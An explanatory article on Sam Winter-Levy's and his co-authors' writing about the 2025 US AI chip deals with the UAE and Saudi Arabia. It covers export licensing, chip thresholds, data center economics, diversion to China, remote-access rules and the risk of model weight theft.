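# Sam Winter-Levy on US AI chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

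## What were the Gulf chip deals, and what did Winter-Levy write about them?

In May 2025, during US President Donald Trump's tour of the Persian Gulf, his administration announced deals that would let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy very large numbers of American AI chips. Both countries had needed US government permission for such purchases since 2023 and had received little of it. Supporters thought the deals would tie two rich states to American technology and draw them away from China. Critics thought the United States was moving a strategic industry to autocracies that share only some of its interests.

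Sam Winter-Levy, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, has written about this choice since 2024. He was previously an editor at Foreign Affairs and has a doctorate in politics from Princeton, according to his Carnegie profile, *Sam Winter-Levy*. He also teaches at Johns Hopkins, according to Just Security's *Sam Winter-Levy* page. He wrote much of this work with Alasdair Phillips-Robins, then a fellow in the same Carnegie program. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so the views are their own.

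The main pieces, in order:

- Late 2024: Winter-Levy, in *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy*, reported for Foreign Affairs on that September's AI summit in Riyadh, and on officials in Washington who hoped to use computing power to draw the Gulf away from China.
- December 13, 2024: Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie paper, described three strategies for AI exports.
- May 8, 2025: Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, argued in Foreign Policy against unlimited chip sales to the Gulf.
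- Also May 8, 2025: Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, compared ways to replace a Biden-era export rule.
- May 16, 2025: Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* Are Any Good, offered a checklist while Trump was still in the region.
- Mid-2025: Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, which Winter-Levy contributed to, went through what the announcements had left open.
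- June 8, 2026: Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modeled the economics of data centers in ten countries and advised Washington to work with the Gulf without relying on it too heavily.
- July 2026: Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), by Winter-Levy and co-authors, criticized a new rule that freed most chip sales to the UAE from licensing.

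### Why anyone wants hundreds of thousands of chips

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Developers use these chips to train a model, which means adjusting the billions of numbers (the model weights) that determine how it behaves, and then to run the finished model for users. One chip can do very little of either job, so companies connect thousands of them in data centers. People usually call the resulting computing power "compute."

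Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy count one GB200, a later Nvidia chip, as about 2.5 H100s. When they wrote, the world's largest AI data center, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, reportedly held around 200,000 H100s, and xAI planned to install up to a million GB200s there. El Capitan, the US government supercomputer that runs nuclear simulations, has 44,000 advanced chips. The most ambitious AI companies already had far more, because they were betting that training on more compute would keep producing better models.

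Revenue is another reason to host the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. They add that a government hosting the chips can tax and regulate whoever operates them, and can run military models on its own soil without worrying that a foreign provider will cut it off in a crisis. Hosting doesn't give a country full control, though, because the hardware still comes from abroad and a foreign company may own both the data center and the models in it.

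Saudi Arabia wants an AI industry that can replace oil exports. In the UAE, the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chairs the country's leading AI company, G42, and oversees state investment funds worth $1.5 trillion. In Foreign Policy, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that Sheikh Tahnoon is reportedly convinced AI could soon match people at every task. Both governments had the money and the energy but lacked the chips.

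### How export licenses work

An export license is US government permission to ship a controlled product to a foreign buyer. Whether a seller needs one depends on the product and the destination, and US regulations sort destination countries into groups. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the UAE belonged to two groups, D:3 and D:4, that limited its access to several license exceptions. An exception lets a seller ship without applying for a license if the sale meets set conditions. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India then shared, but the designation did not authorize any exports.

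The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State can each review an application and vote to deny it or attach conditions. A big request may involve many rounds of questions to the companies, and if officials can't agree, they pass the dispute to more senior officials, in theory as far as the president. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought this process would stall if Washington tried to put thousands of chip orders through it without an overall policy. The process is slow, but it lets the US government impose terms, so much of the later argument is about what happens when a country no longer has to go through it.

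### From the 2023 restrictions to the diffusion rule

Washington first restricted advanced chip sales to China and other adversaries in 2022. In late 2023, the Biden administration extended the controls to more countries in the Middle East and Central Asia. The worry, according to ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw*, was that chips might reach China through Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had deep ties with Chinese technology firms. Export officials call such a transfer diversion. The new rule required a license for sales, and the administration did let some chips through, but it effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from both countries and stalled several large projects.

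The best-known exception to the freeze came from Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024. The US government was not formally a party to the deal, but senior officials publicly endorsed it after negotiations focused on security commitments. G42 reportedly sold its stakes in some Chinese firms and removed equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese technology company under US sanctions. Microsoft still waited a long time for licenses and repeatedly complained about the delays. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Chinese officials were citing those delays as proof that America was an arrogant and unreliable partner. The US and UAE governments never reached a broader agreement under Biden.

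In January 2025, in its last weeks, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called "unprecedented". It divided the world into three groups. A small set of close allies could buy chips with almost no restrictions. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained barred. Everyone else, the Gulf states included, went into a middle group with limits:

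- A company could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.
- Each country could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington.
- Data center companies that met strict security and reporting standards could go beyond the country cap. A trusted US cloud provider could put up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and up to 25 percent in the whole group. A foreign company that met the standards could reach 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027.
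- Nobody could build the very largest clusters in these countries, and the rule also restricted where companies could keep the weights of models trained on such clusters.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the structure was sound but some details were wrong. They would have moved Israel, Poland and the whole EU into the favored group and dropped the 7 percent limit. They would also have cut the license-free allowance to about 300 chips, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and collect the allowance for each.

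The rule was due to take effect on May 15, 2025, but never did, because the Trump administration announced on May 12 that it would rescind it. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes the Gulf chip sales as "a move enabled by" this rollback, which seems only partly right. The caps would certainly have hindered deals on this scale, but the 2023 license requirement was a separate measure that stayed in force, so each shipment to the Gulf still needed approval.

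### What the May 2025 deals contained

Neither government published a full text. The UAE terms come mostly from press reports, which Just Security collected:

- The UAE could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia AI chips a year.
- G42 would get a fifth of them, or about 100,000 a year. The rest would go to US companies operating data centers in the UAE.
- G42 and several US companies would build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with room for up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. Its first project, Stargate UAE, brought in OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.
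- Saudi Arabia would get access to around 1 gigawatt of AI computing power, starting with an order of 18,000 Nvidia chips.

One gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power plant, and a 5-gigawatt campus would draw more power than London does on average. If the yearly quota was in B200s, filling the site would have taken five years. The planned campus was larger than any other major AI infrastructure project announced by then.

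War on the Rocks reports that the buyer of the 18,000 chips was Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia launched that month under its Public Investment Fund. Sources differ on how much money Saudi Arabia committed in return. Just Security describes a broader package worth $600 billion, while Phenomenal World (2026) says the Saudis pledged up to $1 trillion.

Many details were undisclosed, and some may not have been decided. It was unclear how the US companies would divide their four-fifths of the UAE's chips, what they would have to do to get a share, and whether G42 would manage or have access to chips it didn't own. The campus might be one giant cluster or several smaller ones, and a single cluster would be easier for one national project to take over. According to Just Security, it was also unknown who would be able to use the data centers remotely, what security conditions would come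 with the chips, and what penalties Washington could impose for violations. These gaps make it difficult to call the May announcements good or bad on their own terms, and the article made no such judgment.

The Commerce Department did not approve the first large shipments until November 2025, and since July 2026 the UAE government and approved companies have needed no license, as Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports.

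### Control, diffusion and leverage

Winter-Levy's December 2024 paper came before all of this and aimed to map a debate. He had interviewed dozens of people over three months, including officials and analysts in Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh, and sorted their views into three strategies, which he called "crude, stylized groupings".

Supporters of control would limit the most advanced chips and models to a small group of close allies, excluding the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India. Their clearest spokesman was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In a widely read memo of June 2024, he predicted AI breakthroughs within a few years, large enough to shift the global balance of power. If he is right, even a short lead matters a great deal, and putting data centers where a host government could seize them looks reckless. Some supporters also argue that a race between the United States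 and China already pushes both to cut corners on safety, and that more countries at the frontier would leave everyone less time for testing.

Supporters of diffusion want American technology to spread abroad as fast as possible. (The name is confusing because the AI diffusion rule restricted exports. The 2025 Carnegie article calls this strategy "promotion.") They tend to expect AI to work like electricity, changing economies over decades as firms learn to use it, so they think who adopts the technology widely matters much more than who has the best chips in a given year. Their historical example is Britain, whose attempt to keep its textile machinery to itself during the Industrial Revolution mostly just shrank the market for its own manufacturers. They also worry that customers who can't buy American will buy Chinese and find it expensive to switch back.

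The first two camps disagree largely about how quickly AI will advance. People who expect abrupt, enormous advances in the next few years will probably lean toward control, and those who expect gradual change toward diffusion.

Leverage, the middle position, means selling the chips country by country in exchange for concessions. Its supporters differ over what to ask for. Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would ask only for AI safety and security measures, while others would also bargain for UN votes, military access or reduced ties with Huawei. This strategy depends less directly on a forecast about AI, but it requires a good estimate of how badly the other side wants the chips and whether it could get them elsewhere. If Washington underestimates its bargaining power, it sells a strategic technology for minor concessions, and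 if it asks for too much, it loses the deal and perhaps the market. Winter-Levy thought the Biden administration was leaning toward leverage, but he did not endorse one strategy himself, and wrote that all three "have elements to recommend them".

### From mapping the debate to taking a side

By May 2025 he and Phillips-Robins had come out against selling hundreds of thousands or millions of chips to the Gulf. But they did not oppose all sales, writing in the Foreign Policy essay that "a hard bargain does not mean no bargain." Under the deal they wanted, US companies could build some data centers with local partners such as G42, but would have to keep their largest and most advanced operations elsewhere. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries and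 let Americans verify how and where the technology was being used.

In the 2024 paper's terms, this position combines leverage with an upper limit taken from control. In their Carnegie article of the same day, the authors also warned that the government lacked the staff to negotiate dozens of separate chip deals at once. They preferred general rules for groups of countries, supplemented by individual deals.

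A week later, with the first agreements signed, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy listed four things to check in any such deal. They expected some of these details to become public and others to reach only Congress and the executive branch, and they thought negotiators might leave a few to be settled later.

1. Chip numbers: how many chips can the buyer get, and how soon? This determines whether it could build a data center that competes with the largest American ones. The reports gave a yearly figure for the UAE. For Saudi Arabia there was only the first order, plus company announcements that suggested hundreds of thousands of chips over five years.
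2. Beneficiaries: do the chips go to a single state-backed company or to several competitors? The authors preferred several. Where one company was to receive very large shipments, they suggested making it a joint venture with an American firm or a subsidiary of one.
3. Security measures: what stops the buyer from misusing the chips or passing them on, and can US officials check? The authors wanted legal guarantees from the host government as well as inspections and regular reports.
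4. Concessions: what did the other side agree to? For the Gulf they put limits on investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors near the top. They gave much less weight to the promised hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in the United States, because such totals often include projects that were already under way.

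## Would the deals move frontier AI out of the United States?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put chip numbers and beneficiaries on their checklist mainly because they feared that large enough sales would move frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems and the work of developing them, to the Gulf. As of late November 2026, this had not happened. The largest known AI data centers were all in the United States, and Stargate UAE had no recorded computing power yet. But the plans for 2027 and 2028 are big enough that it could still happen.

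### The offshoring argument

The Foreign Policy essay compares the deals to Russia's sale of Alaska to the United States in 1867 for $7.2 million. Oil has since brought the state more than $180 billion, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought Washington was about to repeat Russia's mistake. They also compared the deals to US dependence on Middle Eastern oil, which the country has struggled for half a century to reduce. They argued that if the infrastructure behind the best AI systems ends up in the Gulf, the new dependence could last just as long.

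Neither comparison fits very well. Russia gave up Alaska for good, whereas AI chips need replacing after three to five years, so the Gulf states will have to buy more. *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, notes that compute depends on chips, software, energy and data centers, with no single place where one country can capture the supply. An oil-style embargo would therefore be much harder to carry out. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a country with even a single-digit share of the world's compute could probably do real harm if it could credibly threaten to switch that compute off.

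The economic part of the argument is stronger. In 2025 every major AI company was trying to buy every chip it could, so selling more to Gulf companies left fewer for American ones. According to the essay, selling only to US companies that build in the Gulf wouldn't solve the problem either. Once one developer uses cheap Gulf energy and capital, its rivals feel pressure to do the same, which the authors called "a race to the bottom."

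The article in Just Security also argues that companies that can build in the Gulf will spend less time lobbying for permitting and energy reform at home. That makes it harder to build in the United States, which makes the Gulf more attractive. The article suggests that Washington could require the big cloud companies to keep a high minimum share of their AI chips in the United States, or could release later batches of Gulf chips only if building at home keeps pace.

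The point about scarce chips applies best to G42's own fifth of the UAE quota, because an American company that runs its chips in Abu Dhabi can still use them, even if the United States loses the data center. According to Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy*, the UAE also committed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. That would help if the UAE keeps its promise, but Emirati money doesn't produce more chips, and a data center with an Emirati investor still needs a permit and a grid connection.

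The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the UAE's AI campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. An unnamed administration official quoted by Just Security went further, suggesting that the most powerful AI training facility in 2029 could be in the UAE.

### How many chips would be too many?

On May 16, 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put rough numbers on the risk:

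- Tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would be manageable. A buyer could use that many to model nuclear weapons or analyze intelligence, but a limit this low would be impractical, since customers around the world can already rent clusters of that size remotely.
- More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centers in the near future.
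- More than a million H100-equivalents by 2027 for a single company could be enough for the world's largest AI training cluster.

They used as their benchmark the diffusion rule's limit of 320,000 H100-equivalents for a trusted foreign company by 2027. They expected that much computing power to be about twelve months, or one model generation, behind the frontier by then. They also noted that chips alone don't guarantee a competitive model, because many of the countries that want them are short of talent.

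Whether the UAE deal crosses these lines depends on a detail that the press reports left unclear. The yearly quota of 500,000 might count actual chips of the newest type, or it might count H100-equivalents. At the authors' rate of 2.5 H100s per new chip, the two readings come out like this:

| Buyer and period | If the quota counts new chips | If it counts H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| G42, one year | 250,000 | 100,000 |
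| G42, two years | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Whole UAE, two years | 2,500,000 | 1,000,000 |

G42 reaches 400,000 chips in about nineteen months on the first reading and in four years on the second. With its one-fifth share, it doesn't reach a million by 2027 on either reading. The warning about a million chips dates from when the administration was reportedly considering a deal of that size with G42 itself.

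The choice of unit also matters more over time. A quota of actual chips allows more computing power whenever Nvidia releases a faster chip, while a quota of H100-equivalents allows a fixed amount even as everyone else's clusters grow.

Saudi Arabia's first order is much easier to assess. Humain's 18,000 chips have about as much computing power as 45,000 H100s, which the authors considered enough for serious commercial work but not enough to threaten the American lead.

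### The thresholds a year and a half later

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and other public evidence. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page dates the latest update of this database to November 23, 2026. At that point the largest sites were:

- Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents
- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with about 1,019,000
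- The Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses, with about 818,000

When Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy set their thresholds, the world's largest data center had about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that the size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A cluster of 400,000 H100-equivalents would have been twice the size of the largest data center when the thresholds were set, but only a little over a quarter the size of the largest one in November 2026. A cluster of one million would have ranked third by then.

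The reasoning behind the thresholds has held up better than the numbers. The authors wanted Gulf companies to stay about a generation behind, or roughly a year. If the computing power of the largest cluster keeps doubling every seven months, a cluster that is a year behind will have a bit less than a third as much. That ratio would be a more durable limit than any fixed number of chips.

By this measure, Stargate UAE might come too close. On its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* page, Epoch AI projects that the site will have about 253,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and about 2 million in early 2028. Meta's Hyperion, the largest American site at that time, should have about 3.7 million, so Stargate UAE would be over half its size, or roughly six months behind it.

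This forecast is shaky. Epoch's latest satellite image of the site, from November 2025, shows only two partly finished buildings, enough for the first 200 megawatts. The finished site would also need about 800,000 chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, which is eight years of G42's reported share of the chip quota. Faster chips would reduce that number, and the UAE's exemption from licensing since July 2026 may have made the quota irrelevant.

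The rest of the 5-gigawatt campus now looks less likely to become a single cluster. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes plans to spread the later data centers across the country, while work on the first gigawatt continues with some added protection. The five largest sites by planned size in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* are all in the United States.

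The amount of computing power in Saudi Arabia is still small. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 new megawatts are for an unnamed US customer. The whole expansion would add a little over 100,000 H100-equivalents if it had the ratio of chips to power that Epoch expects in the first phase of Stargate UAE.

### Who owns the chips?

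Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy were most concerned about a single state-backed company controlling a very large cluster. Several competing companies with the same number of chips would be more likely to use them for ordinary commercial products. A government could still try to pool those chips to train one huge model, but it would first have to nationalize separate data centers and make them work together, which would not be straightforward. Because a government could still try this, they wanted an overall limit as well as a split between companies.

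The joint ventures and American subsidiaries they suggested for big shipments would give US officials someone in the United States to hold responsible, but oversight would still be limited. American cloud companies have limited knowledge of what their customers do with rented chips, and it may be unclear which government has the final say over an American data center on Emirati soil.

Just Security's article describes an arrangement in which G42 owns the whole cluster and US companies have the exclusive right to rent their portion as especially risky. Stargate UAE may turn out close to this, since Epoch thinks that G42 probably owns the chips and that OpenAI will use them. OpenAI would then decide what runs on the cluster from day to day, but in a serious dispute the hardware would belong to a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. The reported four-fifths share for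 American companies is much less reassuring if it only means a right to rent.

### What is a Gulf location worth?

The "race to the bottom" argument assumes that companies have a strong financial reason to build in the Gulf. The June 2026 paper by Phillips-Robins and colleagues allows a rough check of this assumption. They modeled the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States.

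The model adds up twelve years of revenues and costs, plus an estimate of what the business would be worth afterwards. It discounts future money by about 6 percent a year after inflation. It assumes that a data center earns the same revenue in every country and replaces its chips every four years. For an American data center, the total is about $10 billion.

Speed matters most among the factors that differ between countries. A one-year delay costs the American data center about $550 million, while a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the upfront cost and have similar prices everywhere. Electricity costs less than 5 percent of annual revenue in the model's American baseline. Cheap Gulf energy, which the 2025 essay treated as a major temptation, therefore looks like a fairly weak reason to move, and getting power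 quickly is a better one.

"Time to power," the time from a data center's approval to its first running chips, is an estimated 22 months in the UAE, where officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, and 24 months in the United States. It is about 34 months in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Overall, the Emirati data center is worth about 3.5 percent more than the American one.

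The UAE's 3.5 percent advantage is small. In the same model, 5 percent more revenue raises a data center's value by about 8.5 percent, so a company that could earn roughly 2 percent more at an American site would do just as well there. The two-month lead is worth only about 1 percent at the model's rates, so most of the UAE's advantage must come from other costs or taxes.

The lead is also uncertain. The American projects in Epoch's data averaged 13 months with their own power supply and 25 months with a grid connection. The paper uses 18 and 30 months instead, partly as a precaution, and this five-month increase is larger than the gap between the two countries.

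These baseline results also leave out the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. The authors added two scenarios for it:

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay in the UAE | 6 months | 1 year |
| Increase in building costs other than computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
| UAE value compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

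In the prolonged-war scenario, the UAE falls to sixth of the ten countries. With an eighteen-month delay, it falls only to fourth, so insurance and building costs seem to account for much of the drop.

The authors relied mostly on public data for their model, call their conclusions tentative and put more weight on the trends than on any single figure. They have moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States and describe the war estimates as highly uncertain.

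The model also gives little information about the very largest projects. A 100-megawatt data center is no longer big enough for frontier training, and Colossus 2 draws more than twelve times as much power. For a site that size, the harder problem may be finding enough power in one place. The UAE could also face this problem. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

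### Does the United States need foreign energy?

In the 2025 essay, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called worries about the need for foreign energy "overblown." They thought much of the problem was regulatory and that companies would find ways to build at home if federal and state governments fixed permitting. If that failed, they argued, Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway had plenty of energy and were far more reliable than the Gulf states.

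A year later, Winter-Levy and his co-authors wrote that the United States "cannot build the AI future alone." They cited an estimate that AI data centers will probably draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The US grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity, but by one estimate it added only around 50 gigawatts of steady supply between 2000 and 2023. Public opposition to data centers was growing, and legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma had proposed bills to block new ones. Winter-Levy and his co-authors also expected many foreign customers to need computing power close to home, for speed or because of privacy and data laws.

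These two positions aren't fully consistent. The authors treated foreign sites as a fallback in 2025 but as a necessity in 2026, so they had clearly become less confident about building at home. Their view of the Gulf changed much less. In both pieces they accepted some American data centers there and wanted allied democracies to host most of what the United States couldn't build itself.

The 2026 paper calls this group of allies a "democratic compute coalition," which would be a loose network with no formal organization. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, northern Europe its cool climate and renewable energy, and Australia its solar potential. The coalition wouldn't have to rely on Gulf money either, since Norway's state pension fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Members would speed up approvals for each other's investments and agree on common security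 and transparency standards. They might also get easier access to American chips under a negotiated version of the diffusion rule's tiers.

The authors argue against relying heavily on the Gulf partly because its governments have ties to China and an interest in surveillance, and partly because data centers there could be attacked, a danger that became obvious when Iran struck Amazon data centers in March 2026. They also doubt that the region has enough electricity. The Gulf countries together produced just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. Data centers drawing 100 gigawatts around the clock would use about 876 terawatt-hours a year, more than the whole region produced.

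The coalition's main weakness is speed, the factor that matters most in the authors' own model. Germany and South Korea need well over three years to get a data center running, and Australia had no publicly known major AI cluster. The authors reply that delays are policy choices. The Stargate site in Abilene, for instance, got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks. But the US government can't fix the German grid, and a company that needs power next year will choose from the sites that exist. For now the idea looks most realistic in Finland and Canada, which rank closest to the United States among its allies in the model.

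### Soliman's case for building in the Gulf

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to embrace the partnership. In *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, Soliman (2025) describes the UAE and Saudi Arabia as potential AI "backends" for emerging markets in Asia and Africa. He thinks they could form a US-aligned network that outpaces China over time. He points out that both countries have chosen American technology and invested in AI infrastructure in the United States. If Washington turns them away out of suspicion, or because they aren't democracies, he expects China to quickly take its place.

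In *From Crude to Compute*, a Middle East Institute report, Soliman (2025) also draws a comparison with oil, expecting compute to shape power in this century as oil did in the last. Unlike Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who want the United States to avoid depending on the Gulf, he favors a partnership. He recommends that Washington treat all six Gulf monarchies as trusted AI allies and speed up their approvals.

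Part of this is compatible with the offshoring argument. Running finished models for customers in Kenya or Pakistan doesn't require the world's largest training cluster, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would allow American companies to build some data centers in the Gulf. They disagree with Soliman about limits. Trusted-ally status with fast approvals would make it much harder to keep Emirati companies a generation behind, and Soliman doesn't share the view that how much compute a country hosts should depend on its political system.

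The 2026 Carnegie paper raises two practical objections to serving so much of the world from the Gulf. One is that the region is too far from much of Asia for uses that need very fast responses, though the authors concede that this delay hardly matters for most AI use today. The stronger objection is that if a country's laws require data to stay within its borders, a server in Abu Dhabi is no more use than one in Texas.

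Both sides also assume the Gulf has plenty of money for this, but that has become less certain in Saudi Arabia. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that Humain was preparing to sell shares to the public and raise billions in new capital as the kingdom curbed its spending, and that it could struggle to find enough customers.

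## Can advanced chips be kept secure in the Gulf?

Limits on the number of chips wouldn't determine what happens to them after delivery. Someone could ship them to China, or a Chinese company could rent them over the internet. A spy could copy the models that run on them. The host government could use the chips for surveillance or take over the data center, and an enemy could bomb it.

Export rules can make the first two fairly difficult. They offer much less protection against the host government and none against missiles. The safeguards proposed in May 2025 did not cover military attack, which has since done the most visible damage.

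### The safeguards proposed in May 2025

In their checklist, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy asked for five kinds of protection:

1. Ownership and equipment: companies that receive many chips must cut their financial ties to China, Russia and other US adversaries, and strip out technology from those countries. A Chinese investment firm couldn't own part of a major data center, for example, and its network couldn't run on Huawei equipment.
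2. Cybersecurity: large data centers that develop or run advanced models must follow the US National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI securely. They must also meet standards equivalent to those for federal contractors that handle unclassified data.
3. Remote use: Chinese customers may not use the chips over a network to train advanced models, or for military or intelligence work.
4. Re-export: the buyer needs US permission before passing chips to anyone else.
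5. Reporting: the buyer regularly tells Washington where the chips are and how it protects them, and cooperates with US investigators.

The main penalty would be the loss of future export licenses. The Foreign Policy article also called on the Gulf states to write their own export control laws and keep American technology separate from Chinese technology.

### Chips that end up in China

The most obvious danger is diversion, in which a Gulf buyer resells some of its chips or a middleman ships them to China. The Foreign Policy essay's evidence for this risk is mostly about the Gulf states' ties to China. China is the UAE's largest non-oil trading partner, and the two countries' air forces have trained together in Xinjiang. Sheikh Tahnoon has deep connections in Beijing. China is also Saudi Arabia's top trading partner and the biggest buyer of its oil, and the kingdom is a dialogue partner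 of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security group that China leads.

The usual reply is that G42 has sold its stakes in some Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy were not fully convinced, because China didn't protest when G42 cut ties with Huawei in 2023. They called this "a revealing silence," since Beijing usually objects when a country drops Chinese technology. They seem to mean that China didn't think it had lost much. The silence is weak evidence of that, because Beijing may have wanted to stay on good terms with the UAE. Inspectors can at least check whether the Huawei equipment is gone.

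Saudi Arabia has not gone as far. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, Huawei still has a role in the 5G network of the Saudi telecom company STC, although Washington has pressed Riyadh about this since 2019.

A buyer's ties to China give it an opportunity, and perhaps a motive, to pass chips on, but they don't show that it has done so. Neither the essay nor the checklist cites a case of chips going from the Gulf to China, and the checklist names India and Southeast Asia as the hot spots for smuggling.

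A Chinese company can't easily buy advanced chips for its own data center in Dubai. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is located.

American companies were also supposed to operate about four-fifths of the UAE's chips. War on the Rocks argues more broadly that American cloud controls and compliance terms bring a partner's technology into line with US security preferences. American operation is a good safeguard against diversion. Microsoft or Oracle would risk far more than it could gain by letting chips disappear, and inspectors can count the chips in a few large, known buildings, though smaller local buyers are harder to watch.

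### Renting instead of buying

A company in Shanghai can use chips in Abu Dhabi remotely. Location reports and re-export permissions don't guard against this, because the chips stay at their approved site.

Some defense hawks would therefore bar all customers from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy opposed this because they thought the United States benefits when Chinese customers depend on foreign cloud services. They also feared that a total ban would split the digital world further and undercut America's long-standing defense of an open internet. Their proposal would let a Chinese retailer keep renting servers but prevent a Chinese AI lab from training an advanced model on them.

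The two are hard to tell apart because cloud companies can't see much of what their customers do. The people enforcing a rule based on purpose may therefore not have the information they need.

The US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 uses size instead. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said it wanted to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out how the rule works:

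- A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export rules. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.
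- Data centers that share work as a single system count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked sites.
- The rule also covers later changes. A data center that starts serving Chinese customers after it has bought its chips may need a license too.
- Data centers that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

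For large commercial customers, the rule is stricter than the May 2025 proposal, because they need a license even if they have no interest in training advanced models. Smaller customers can carry on, so the rule isn't the total ban that the authors opposed. A few hundred H100s are far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. How much Chinese companies lose will depend on how readily the Commerce Department grants licenses.

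The rule applies worldwide, so it seems to cover even the UAE buyers that have not needed an ordinary license since July 2026. Its main weakness is probably that it depends on sellers knowing who their customers are, and a Chinese company could try to rent through a front company.

### Stealing the models

An American company that runs its model on servers in Abu Dhabi has to put a copy of the model weights there, and anyone who steals that copy has the model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the chip limits that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed would do little to prevent such a theft.

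Winter-Levy's 2024 paper contains the fullest version of the argument, though he was setting out the case for control there before making his own. According to that case, physical access would make it easier for a host government to steal weights, training data and research insights. Saudi agents, for example, stole sensitive information from Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and Winter-Levy noted that such an operation would be even easier on Saudi soil. The case for control also includes the risk of theft by China, since Chinese spies can work more easily in the Gulf, where programs for catching disloyal employees lag far behind those of Western allies.

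By May 2025, Winter-Levy and Phillips-Robins were themselves writing that the risk of American intellectual property leaking to adversaries "remains very real."

The Twitter case shows that a Gulf government was willing to plant or recruit people inside an American technology company. But Twitter was based in San Francisco, so keeping a model in the United States doesn't remove that danger.

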